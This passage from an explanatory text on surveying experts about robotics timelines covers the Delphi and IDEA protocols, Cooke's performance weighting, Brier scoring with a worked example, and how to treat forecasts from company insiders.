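The report should give the median, the spread, the number of people and the response rate for each affiliation. Suppose respondents with equity give a median of 2034 and those without give 2045 (invented dates). The 11-year difference could reflect bias, but people with equity may also know more, or may have joined a company because they were already optimistic. If the report gave only a combined median of 2041, readers couldn't see the difference and judge it for themselves.

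### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers have developed several ways to combine experts' answers without letting the loudest or most senior person decide. The oldest is the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons, and the experts may revise what they said. They repeat this process until the answers stop changing much.

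Delphi seems to improve accuracy somewhat. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999. Compared with simple averages of people who never saw each other's answers, Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods. Agreement at the end is weak evidence by itself, since people may move towards the median merely because it is the median.

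The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. Each expert first researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses them with a facilitator, who clears up ambiguous wording and brings out contrary evidence. The experts don't have to agree. Each gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average those.

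Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 measurable events on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than the individual forecasts, and discussion improved the estimates further. Much of the improvement probably came from averaging, which organisers can do without any protocol.

Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Alongside the real questions, experts answer perhaps ten or 20 whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each, they give a low value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. Many experts give ranges so narrow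 that this happens much more often. Cooke's method scores each expert on calibration and on how narrow their ranges are, then multiplies the two scores. It can give no weight to experts whose calibration is poor.

Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the results. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined calibration and precision. The advantage came from precision, because its ranges were about twice as informative. Its calibration on the questions not used to set the weights was somewhat worse than that of equal weighting.

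That is a reason to prefer equal weights after an IDEA-style discussion when forecasting dates decades away, where overconfidence is the main danger. The organisers can publish a performance-weighted result beside the equal-weighted one. This evidence comes mostly from questions whose answers researchers could check fairly soon, and none of it shows that any method improves forecasts of when robots will reach human level.

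### Scoring the short-term questions

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose three forecasters each choose one probability and apply it to all ten milestones on a list, and three of the ten happen.

| Forecaster | Probability for each | Calculation | Brier score |
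|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 | 0.46 |
| Sceptic | 5% | (3 × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05²) ÷ 10 | 0.27 |
| Moderate | 30% | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 | 0.21 |

The sceptic was right about seven milestones out of ten but still did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would score 0.25, because near-certain answers are penalised heavily when they are wrong.

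The score also gives people a reason to be honest. If an event really has probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best strategy is to set q equal to p. An optimist who exaggerates in public must either repeat the exaggeration in the forecast and expect a worse score, or give an honest forecast that contradicts the public claims.

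The moderate forecaster has the right overall rate but no idea which milestones will be reached. Someone who gave 60% to the three that were reached and 20% to the other seven would score 0.08. An experienced roboticist can probably add this ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, which is a good reason to make the milestones differ in difficulty.

Ten questions are too few to identify the best forecaster with confidence. Even if every milestone independently has a 30% chance, one or none will happen about 15% of the time, and then the sceptic will get the best score. Luck matters even more because robotics milestones aren't independent. A better robot foundation model could lead to five of them in the same month.

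### Company insiders and long-term dates

The people who know most about the state of robotics often work for the companies with the most to gain. They have seen failed attempts that nobody filmed, and they know what unreleased models can do. Excluding them from a survey would lose that information, but treating them like every other respondent would let their interests bias the results.

One solution is to ask insiders mainly for facts and near-term forecasts. An engineer may be biased about 2040 but is unlikely to be badly wrong about how often a robot dropped a plate last month, if the company lets them answer. People who have left the industry can speak more freely, although many still hold shares. Insiders can also forecast their competitors' results, where they don't have the same incentive to be optimistic. The survey should still include insiders' long-term forecasts but report them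 separately. Over time, insiders' accuracy on the one-year questions will show whether their knowledge outweighs their bias.

Those scores are a limited guide to distant dates. In tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, the best forecasters of one year mostly stayed near the top in the next, so short-term forecasting is a real skill. But most of those questions resolved within months. The knowledge of current projects needed to forecast next year's success rate is not enough to forecast 2045, which requires a view about discoveries that nobody has made.

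Evidence on forecasts over decades is scarce because it takes so long to collect. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported on predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts made many years ahead on some subjects, but nobody yet knows whether robotics is one of them. For now, a roboticist's good record on one-year forecasts is a reason to trust their forecast for 2028, but only a weak reason to prefer their date for human-level robots to anyone else's.
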